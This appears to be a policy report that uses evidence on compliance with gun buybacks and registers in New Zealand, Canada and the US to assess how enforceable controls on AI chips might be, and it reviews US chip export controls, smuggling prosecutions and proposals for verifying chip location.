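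Crime figures cannot show how many owners complied. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) point out in *Australia* that the country already had strict gun control and little gun crime, so the new restrictions could hardly have made much difference to violent crime as a whole. Crime might therefore have stayed much the same whether or not most owners complied.

### Dividing the same number by different estimates

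New Zealand passed its ban in April 2019, less than a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The police held 605 collection events and accepted guns at police stations and some dealers' shops. A machine press bent each gun in three places, and staff tracked the pieces until they were shredded. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) found no sign that any gun had gone missing in police custody.

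The police could therefore account for nearly everything they received, but they did not know what share of the banned guns this was, because New Zealand licensed gun owners without registering most guns. They estimated the number of banned guns by assuming that 5 to 20 per cent of the country's rifles and 1 or 2 per cent of its shotguns were banned types, then adding the military-style guns they had on record.

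Almost all the uncertainty comes from the rifles. The police thought New Zealanders owned about 759,000 of them, so raising the share assumed to be banned by one percentage point added about 7,600 guns to the estimate. The table shows the 61,332 guns that owners had handed in or modified by February 2020 as a share of four of the police estimates.

| Police estimate | Banned guns before the scheme | Share handed in or modified |
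|---|---|---|
| Low, March 2019 | 54,910 | 112% |
| Low, April 2019 | 60,000 | 102% |
| High, March 2019 | 172,525 | 36% |
| High, April 2019 | 240,000 | 26% |

Owners cannot hand in more guns than exist, so if the police counted correctly, both low estimates must have been too low. The collection cannot disprove the high estimates, because it shows only that at least 61,332 guns existed.

People could therefore use the same result to argue for or against the scheme. A defender could point out that the number collected exceeded the lowest estimates. The opposition New Zealand National Party complained that as many as 180,000 illegal guns might remain, which is roughly 240,000 minus 61,332. Neither claim is much evidence of how owners behaved.

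The budget can't be used to measure compliance independently either, because it relied on the same guesses about how many banned guns there were. The government set aside NZ$150 million for compensation on the assumption that owners would hand in every banned gun, and by February 2020 the police expected to spend about NZ$120 million, or 80 per cent of the budget.

The police commissioned the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research to review the estimates. The institute had little confidence in them and thought that even a significant investment in better data would not change this. Import records did not use the same categories as the ban, and an owner could make some legal guns illegal by adding a large magazine, then legal again by removing it. The Auditor-General concluded that without a reliable total he could not judge whether the scheme had been value for money.

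### What a register adds

The police did have a record of one group of banned guns, the military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed a special endorsement on their licences. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 of the 15,037 on record. Another 4,211 were going through other official procedures, such as applications to keep a gun for a permitted purpose. This accounted for 95 per cent of the recorded guns, and the police were following up on the remaining 817.

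Even this record was imperfect. At different times the police had put the total at between 13,175 and 15,037, so the share handed in was between 67 and 76 per cent. The range is far wider for the other banned guns. Owners handed in roughly 51,000 of those, which is between 23 and 123 per cent of the estimates.

The 95 per cent figure does not measure how much registration improves compliance. The police telephoned these owners directly, and the owners had already accepted extra checks to get the endorsement. They may have been unusually law-abiding, or they may have realised that the police knew what they had. Besides supplying the total, registration gives inspectors a list of people to call and makes hiding a gun riskier.

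A register also has to be kept accurate. New Zealand once registered ordinary guns, but in the 1970s officials found errors in 66 per cent of the entries. They decided the paper register was not worth its cost, and from 1983 the country stopped requiring registration for most guns. British owners needed police certificates for their handguns, yet shortly before the handgun ban a minister could give only a rough total of 40,000 for the smallest calibre, because the government had no exact central figure (Hansard, 1996).

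Owners may also worry about who else will see the list. In December 2019, a software change that the New Zealand police had not authorised let a user open 436 people's records. The police said the user was a gun dealer. The records of 34 of those people included details such as bank accounts and licence numbers. People still kept coming to the collection events.

### Canada's programme up to late 2026

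Canada banned more than 1,500 gun models in May 2020 and extended the ban in December 2024 and March 2025. Its compensation programme for individual owners did not open nationally until 19 January 2026. Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026) reported that an earlier pilot had collected 25 guns and that several provinces were resisting the programme.

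Owners declared 22,251 guns in the first week (Bronskill, 2026, *Feds say more than 22,000 firearms reported in first week*), about a third of the eventual total. By the 31 March deadline, 37,869 people had declared more than 67,000 guns (Public Safety Canada, 2026, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*). The count later rose as staff finished cases that owners had already opened. Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared*, citing a government answer to parliament, reported 68,793 declared guns, or 41 per cent of the estimated 166,555 in private hands.

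The government had also used other totals. It had set aside almost C$250 million, which it expected to pay for about 136,000 guns, and owners declared 51 per cent of that number. Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* gives an earlier official range of 125,000 to 175,000, which would put the declared share between 39 and 55 per cent.

*Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program* (Giswold and Stanton, 2021), a study for Canada's parliamentary budget officer, compares two estimates of the number of guns covered by the 2020 ban alone. The government estimated about 150,000, of which some 110,000 were registered. The gun industry's association surveyed importers and estimated 518,000. Most of the difference was in guns that owners had never had to register. The government based its figure for these on 2012 records and added 25 per cent for growth. The industry's figure, because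 it was based on imports, might include guns that had since worn out or left the country.

Canada already had a register of restricted and prohibited guns, which listed 1,267,992 of them at the end of 2024, according to openparliament.ca. But it did not cover ordinary rifles and shotguns, and some of the newly banned models had belonged to that category.

Compensation claims from dealers and other businesses are another reason to distrust the official estimate. The government estimated that businesses and individuals together held about 180,000 banned firearms. Subtracting its estimate for individuals leaves only about 13,000 for businesses, but by June 2026 businesses had claimed compensation for 74,073. Unless the two figures count different things, the estimate for businesses was too low by a factor of more than five. The estimate for individuals may be better, but most individuals kept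 no stock records that anyone could check.

Declaring a gun is also different from surrendering it. Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) announced that over 142,000 guns had been "declared, collected, or destroyed" under the programme, a total that combines guns owners had only declared with guns they had handed in. According to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, the department told parliament on 18 November that it would publish the number collected only when the programme concluded. PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), an assessment by a gun-control group, dates the end of the programme to October and also treats the final number as unknown. It adds that laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan had prevented the collection of about 8,600 declared guns.

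Payments give a very rough estimate of how many guns owners handed in. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* reports that federal spending data from the end of September listed C$58.4 million for individuals. The government's budget implied an average of about C$1,800 a gun, so this would cover some 32,000 guns, or just under a fifth of the estimated private stock. The true number could be well above this if payments lagged behind collections, and the average price may have been different.

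### The threat that kept moving

Canada's amnesty was due to end in April 2022. The government has extended it four times, most recently in June 2026, after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. Under the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026), the amnesty now lasts until the 90th day after the appeals end.

Owners who did not declare their guns have lost the compensation, but they can lawfully keep the guns for now if they meet the amnesty's conditions. Suppose an owner could get C$1,800 for a rifle but values keeping it at C$5,000. If waiting carries no other penalty, the owner does better to wait whenever the chance of the court striking down the ban is above 36 per cent. The court agreed to hear the case only 12 days before the declaration deadline, so that step probably influenced few decisions. The government had already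 granted three extensions, so owners knew its deadlines could move.

The amnesty also does not protect everyone. The Canada Gazette's *Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2025)* (2025), which covers the guns banned that March, requires owners to have a valid licence and, for guns that previously required registration, a registration certificate. Someone who had never registered such a gun would take a risk by coming forward. New Zealand let people without licences hand in guns without being prosecuted, but did not pay them. About 9 per cent of the guns collected there came in under that amnesty, so payment was not the only reason people gave up guns.

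### Voluntary buybacks and registration in the United States

American cities and police departments often buy guns from anyone who brings one in, without banning anything. Owners who want a modern pistol for protection can keep it, so these schemes mostly attract people who no longer want a gun. Evelyn Kuhn and colleagues, in *Missing the target* (2002), compared handguns from buybacks in Milwaukee with those used in local homicides and suicides, and found that the buyback guns tended to be older and of smaller calibre.

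In New Zealand, by contrast, assessors rated 58 per cent of the surrendered guns as new or nearly new and only 2 per cent as poor. The law required people to give up guns they still wanted, and the government paid much less for guns in poor condition, so owners had little reason to bring in scrap. This partly answers the worry that holders will pad their declarations when a government pays per item. But someone has to inspect the items, and administering the scheme cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the original estimate.

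Some American states have let owners keep newly banned guns if they register them. New York required registration from 2013, and by mid-2015 about 24,000 people had registered some 44,500 guns. The gun industry estimated that the state had around a million such guns, which would put compliance at about 4 per cent. The industry opposed the law and its estimate may be far too high, but even if the true total were 200,000, fewer than a quarter were registered.

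These owners could have kept their guns by filling in a form, so unwillingness to give them up does not explain why they stayed silent. Many American gun owners fear that the government will later use a register to confiscate the guns listed in it. This is a commitment problem, since the state cannot bind future legislators to let owners keep registered guns. A company asked to declare its AI chips could have the same fear, even if the first agreement lets it keep every chip.

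Before the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that help a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, took effect in March 2019, the government estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000 of them. Individual owners handed only hundreds to the federal firearms agency. This is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it seems, because owners could also destroy the devices at home, and nobody counted how many did. When the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024, owners who had given up their bump stocks without compensation were worse off than owners who had illegally hidden theirs for five years and could now keep them under federal law.

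### Payment, penalties and legitimacy

All three countries used both payment and penalties, so none tested either one alone. Canada may soon provide a partial test of penalties. If the Supreme Court upholds the ban, owners who missed the declaration deadline will have to get rid of their guns without compensation. The number they hand to the police would be only a rough measure of what the threat of prosecution achieves alone, because the owners who most wanted the money have already come forward.

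Canadian businesses responded much more strongly than the government's estimate implied. They could no longer sell the guns to ordinary customers, and a dealer who broke the law would risk the whole business. Private owners could still value a gun they could not legally sell. The same ban and payment offer could therefore get a much stronger response from one kind of holder than another.

Comparing the provinces gives the best evidence on legitimacy, meaning whether owners think the ban is fair and the government has the right to impose it. Federal law and compensation were the same everywhere, but provincial governments took very different positions. The table compares each province's share of the registered guns affected by the 2020 ban with its share of the guns that owners had declared by 31 March 2026. The first share comes from Giswold and Stanton, and the second is calculated from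 the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026).

| Province | Share of affected registered guns, 2021 | Share of declared guns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 41% | 41% |
| Alberta | 20% | 11% |
| British Columbia | 18% | 23% |
| Quebec | 8% | 14% |
| Saskatchewan | 4% | 2% |

Alberta and Saskatchewan contributed about half as many declarations as their share of registered guns would suggest. Quebec, whose public security minister appeared at the programme's launch, contributed nearly twice its share. Political opposition alone does not explain the pattern, because Ontario's government also resisted the programme and owners there declared almost exactly their share. Alberta and Saskatchewan went further than Ontario and passed laws that obstructed collection, so some owners may have thought it pointless to declare a gun that nobody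 would collect. The comparison leaves out unregistered guns and the models banned later.

An internal government study from 2023, quoted by Western Standard, found that gun owners often thought the ban and buyback were wasteful because neither dealt with smuggled guns. In New Zealand, where parliament had passed the ban almost unanimously, an independent survey at 19 collection events found that 93 per cent of respondents were positive about the experience. But the survey covered only people who had already decided to comply, so it missed any owners who stayed at home because they thought the ban unjust.

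### How far this applies to chips and weights

Most AI chips belong to companies with large data centres. These companies are more like Canada's gun dealers than its private gun owners, because they keep business records, depend on licences and contracts, and value their chips mainly for the income. Fair compensation might therefore persuade them more easily than it persuades a gun collector. But their lawyers can delay enforcement for years, as the legal challenge to Canada's ban has done.

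A hidden rifle needs almost no care and can still work after decades in an attic. A large cluster needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts whenever it runs, which gives inspectors more to look for. The owner could store the chips switched off, but they would fall further behind newer ones each year. Someone hiding chips therefore loses more by waiting for a court case or a change of government than someone hiding guns does.

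Chip makers' sales records should also give a better total than New Zealand's import data, but only if the rules use categories that match the records. A limit on a particular chip model would be fairly easy to compare with sales. A limit on clusters, such as the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100 equivalents, depends partly on how owners connect their chips. Like a New Zealander removing a magazine, an owner could drop below the threshold by splitting a cluster into two unconnected ones, and sales records wouldn't show it if the owner later reconnected them.

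Owners of clusters just above the threshold would probably behave more like gun owners. They might include universities, start-ups and enthusiasts, many of whom would not have heard of the rule or would think it unfair. Buying 24 H100s from a small laboratory at about $30,000 each would cost $720,000, hundreds of times what New Zealand typically paid for a gun. If the government required owners to register their chips, New York's experience suggests that few might comply. The government would do better to compile a register from sales records before announcing a ban, while owners have less reason to hide anything.

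If Canadians kept 100,000 banned guns, the guns would be spread among tens of thousands of people, few of whom would ever act together. But a single government could have 100,000 missing AI chips in one data centre. Holders of model weights would be even harder to count than gun owners or chip holders, because any of them can make more copies.

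## Compliance with controls on AI chip exports

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The rules don't require anyone to surrender chips, but they give some buyers and sellers a reason to lie about where chips are, and officials have spent several years trying to catch those who do. These controls have left more evidence of how chip holders behave than any other restriction on AI chips.

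### What China can buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for chip exports. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. BIS now considers the H200 and similar chips case by case, under conditions set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales to China may not exceed half of US sales of the same product, measured in computing power, and must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

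Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission. BIS can check these statements by any method it chooses, but many of the statements come from the buyer.

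Licence applications for faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, still face a presumption of refusal. Chinese companies cannot avoid the rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. For now, Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200 under licence, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

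Under the rule of 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Chips for a data centre anywhere in the world also need a licence if the centre will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have until mid-February to get a licence.

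A company with 750 H100s could complete, in about a month, a training run that the MIRI draft would ban. A limit on each data centre does not cap how much one customer can rent in total.

### Checking customers and sites

Exporters are supposed to find out who owns a customer and whether its business fits the order. These checks can expose a shell company before a sale, but they can't show what happens to the chips later. Officials and companies visit sites to check that. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers visits effective but too expensive for routine use. Video tours cost less, though a dishonest owner could stage one or fake it with AI. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so she recommends that private companies do much of the checking. That would reduce the agency's workload, but a company that checks its own customers may lose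 sales if it finds a problem.

Advance notice can undermine an inspection. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes an investigation by the news outlet The Information, which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection put the serial numbers of servers already in China on other machines.

Sales records can also mislead an inspector about where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the rest went straight from the factory to another country. A register of AI chips would therefore have to record delivery addresses, and inspectors would have to confirm that the chips stayed at those addresses.

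According to Mondaq (2026), a civil fine for breaking the controls can reach twice the value of the illegal transaction, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. If a smuggler makes a profit of 20 per cent on a shipment and would be fined twice its value if caught, then by the formula for an inspection game, a 9 per cent chance of being caught should be enough to deter smuggling. But a shell company with no assets cannot pay the fine, and a foreign trader may be beyond the reach of American police, so their expected loss is much smaller than the legal penalties would imply.

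### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). Smuggling seems to have grown very quickly after that. Allen's industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024, and by mid-2024 journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks that had each completed deals worth more than $100 million.

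For its second estimate, CNAS (2025) combined press reports with a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards. The total would be about 53,000 chips if every listing were for separate cards and 158,000 if every listing were for servers, and the researchers put it at around 100,000. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may have advertised the same chips, and some sellers may have had no chips at all.

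Epoch AI based its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents on indictments and investigative reports, which pointed to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing by the end of 2025. It then added an allowance for undiscovered smuggling. If the median is right, prosecutors and journalists have found traces of less than half the total.

| Estimate | Period | Range | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
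| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds to low thousands of chips | None given |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents | 660,000 H100 equivalents |

These figures cover different periods and use different units, so they don't measure growth precisely. Still, smuggled chips are an important source of AI computing power for China, making up about a third of the country's total by Epoch's median estimate. Epoch's range would put the share between about a fifth and well over half, assuming that China's other supplies come to around 1.2 million H100 equivalents, as Epoch's figures imply.

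Customs statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smugglers hiding servers from Malaysian customs and declaring them accurately in China. It doesn't prove smuggling of restricted chips, since two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains such chips. The comparison is still useful because no smuggler controls both countries' customs records.

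### Replica servers and the auditors

In March 2026, US prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company posed as the final user while many of the servers went on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, $510 million would buy at most 17,000 H100s.

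Super Micro, a Californian server maker, has acknowledged that the case involves two of its employees and a contractor. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says the men deceived it.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Two of the defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a friendly auditor and helped to produce false leases to make it seem that the customer had room for everything it was buying.

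The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers, labelled to look like the real ones. Prosecutors say they used these for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and showed some to a Commerce Department inspector that December. Security cameras recorded two men preparing the replicas.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Super Micro co-founder accused with him has pleaded not guilty, and the third man was still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea is good evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not establish what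 the other two did.

In its announcement, the Justice Department credited an FBI investigation but did not explain what had prompted it or mention any seized servers. If the allegations are true, the real machines were in China before anyone inspected the replicas.

Counting boxes and reading serial numbers tests only whether a warehouse resembles the owner's list. Switching on a random sample of the servers would be a much better test, especially if the chips had to prove their identity by signing a message with a built-in key, which a replica could not do. In the New York case, however, people at the manufacturer allegedly helped choose the auditor, so a better procedure might not have helped unless someone independent carried it out.

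### Shipments from Texas and New Jersey

An earlier investigation led to a large seizure and the conviction of Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company near Houston and pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 he bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He used false shipping papers and sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors told reporters that more than $50 million for the purchases came from companies and individuals with ties to China.

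Hsu's first shipment left for Singapore in November 2024. Commerce agents intercepted 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Many of the court records were still unavailable when prosecutors announced his plea, so it was not clear what first led agents to him.

Published figures for the value of the chips that authorities stopped differ. Covering Katy News reports that about $50 million worth of chips reached China and that officials stopped $160 million worth, which together would exceed everything Hsu tried to buy. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that agents seized millions of dollars' worth and prevented about $100 million more from leaving. His account fits the total much better, and it implies that the authorities succeeded mostly by blocking future exports rather than by recovering chips.

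Prosecutors announced charges against two other men at the same time, and allege that one of them, Fanyue Gong, had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The complaint, written by a Commerce Department agent (O'Neill 2025), alleges that the conspiracy began in November 2023. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched people relabelling chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and the next day agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. That value would equal roughly 1,000 H100s, which is a good result for one operation but a tiny fraction of any recent estimate of the trade.

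### Locating a chip by signal delay

Visiting every data centre would take far more inspectors than BIS has, so some researchers want chips to help prove their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

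Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The quick reply proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen, unless someone has extracted the chip's key.

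A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that would include southern China. But an honest owner's data centre might reply just as slowly if it has a poor connection. Owners can add delay but cannot remove it, so the method works well for clearing honest owners but poorly for proving that others are dishonest. It also works less well near a border, where even a short delay may leave both countries possible.

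The check cannot show who is using a chip remotely or what it is running. It also cannot find a chip that is boxed, switched off or disconnected. Avellar suggests using it for routine monitoring and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. That is sensible if owners must keep their chips responding. If chips are allowed to stop responding for weeks without explanation, a smuggled chip will look the same as an unplugged one.

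### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report where chips are. NVIDIA (2026) presented it mainly as a tool for managing large numbers of chips. Customers install an open-source program that reads data from each server and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine on Blackwell and newer chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

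The software was optional at first. Nvidia then began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not announced a timetable or any penalty for refusing.

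The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. Even at a company that installed it, the software would not show which customers used the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and is under investigation in both countries for possible diversion, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed, but even a correct count would not show who used them.

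The US government also seems unwilling to rely on software that owners install themselves. It has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

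In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law.

A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward informants with 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a $20 million fine, the reward would be $2 million to $6 million. An informant might get nothing for exposing a shell company that could not pay.

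### China's objections and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked for documents about any "backdoor" that could give outsiders access to the chips.

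Nvidia denied that its chips had one. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected proposals for a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely, in a post on the company's blog. He argued that hackers would eventually find and use it. He contrasted it with features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses and controls. Fleet Intelligence follows the same principle, and Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip.

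Reber's security argument is strong against a kill switch but weaker against location checks, because a chip can sign a message without giving anyone power to turn it off. China may still reasonably doubt that location checks will stay separate from a kill switch. The software's code is open, but Chinese officials would have to examine the chip itself to be sure it had no other hidden functions, and reports of hidden trackers have probably added to their doubts. An agreement that used American chips to monitor China would therefore need a way for Chinese engineers to check the hardware.

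### If a government were hiding the chips

China's government never agreed to the American export rules, so smuggling by Chinese companies and foreign traders is poor evidence of whether the government would keep a treaty it had signed. In 2023 CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs were driving the smuggling more than any state-backed network was. The smuggling has grown enormously since, and the people involved have mostly behaved as profit-seekers would.

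Many of the successes in enforcing the export controls depended on police powers. Agents intercepted chips in Atlanta, sent someone undercover into a warehouse in New Jersey and made arrests in California. Singapore's police opened their own inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies, and American officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025. If China's government were hiding chips on its own territory, its police would protect the site. The government could also change its customs figures, which now show a gap when compared with Malaysia's.

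It would have less control over records abroad. If a chip maker's books showed 20,000 chips delivered to a company in Malaysia, and inspectors there found only replicas, they would know the chips were missing, even if they could not prove where the chips had gone. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore also need the cooperation of the countries through which chips pass. These countries might be easier to persuade than either great power, since they already risk trade penalties under the November rule if they tolerate evasion.

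Chips already smuggled into China would make an accurate register difficult from the start. A Chinese company that declared 5,000 of them to American inspectors would be handing over evidence against its suppliers, and might be unable to buy more. Companies might therefore make false declarations even if their government wanted an honest register. Washington could promise not to use the declarations in prosecutions, but it would have to forgive people it has spent years pursuing.

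The American system gives no comparable information about chips that China makes for itself. Nvidia's sales records do not include them and its software does not track them, so no foreign seller would notice if the Chinese government kept back part of its factories' output.
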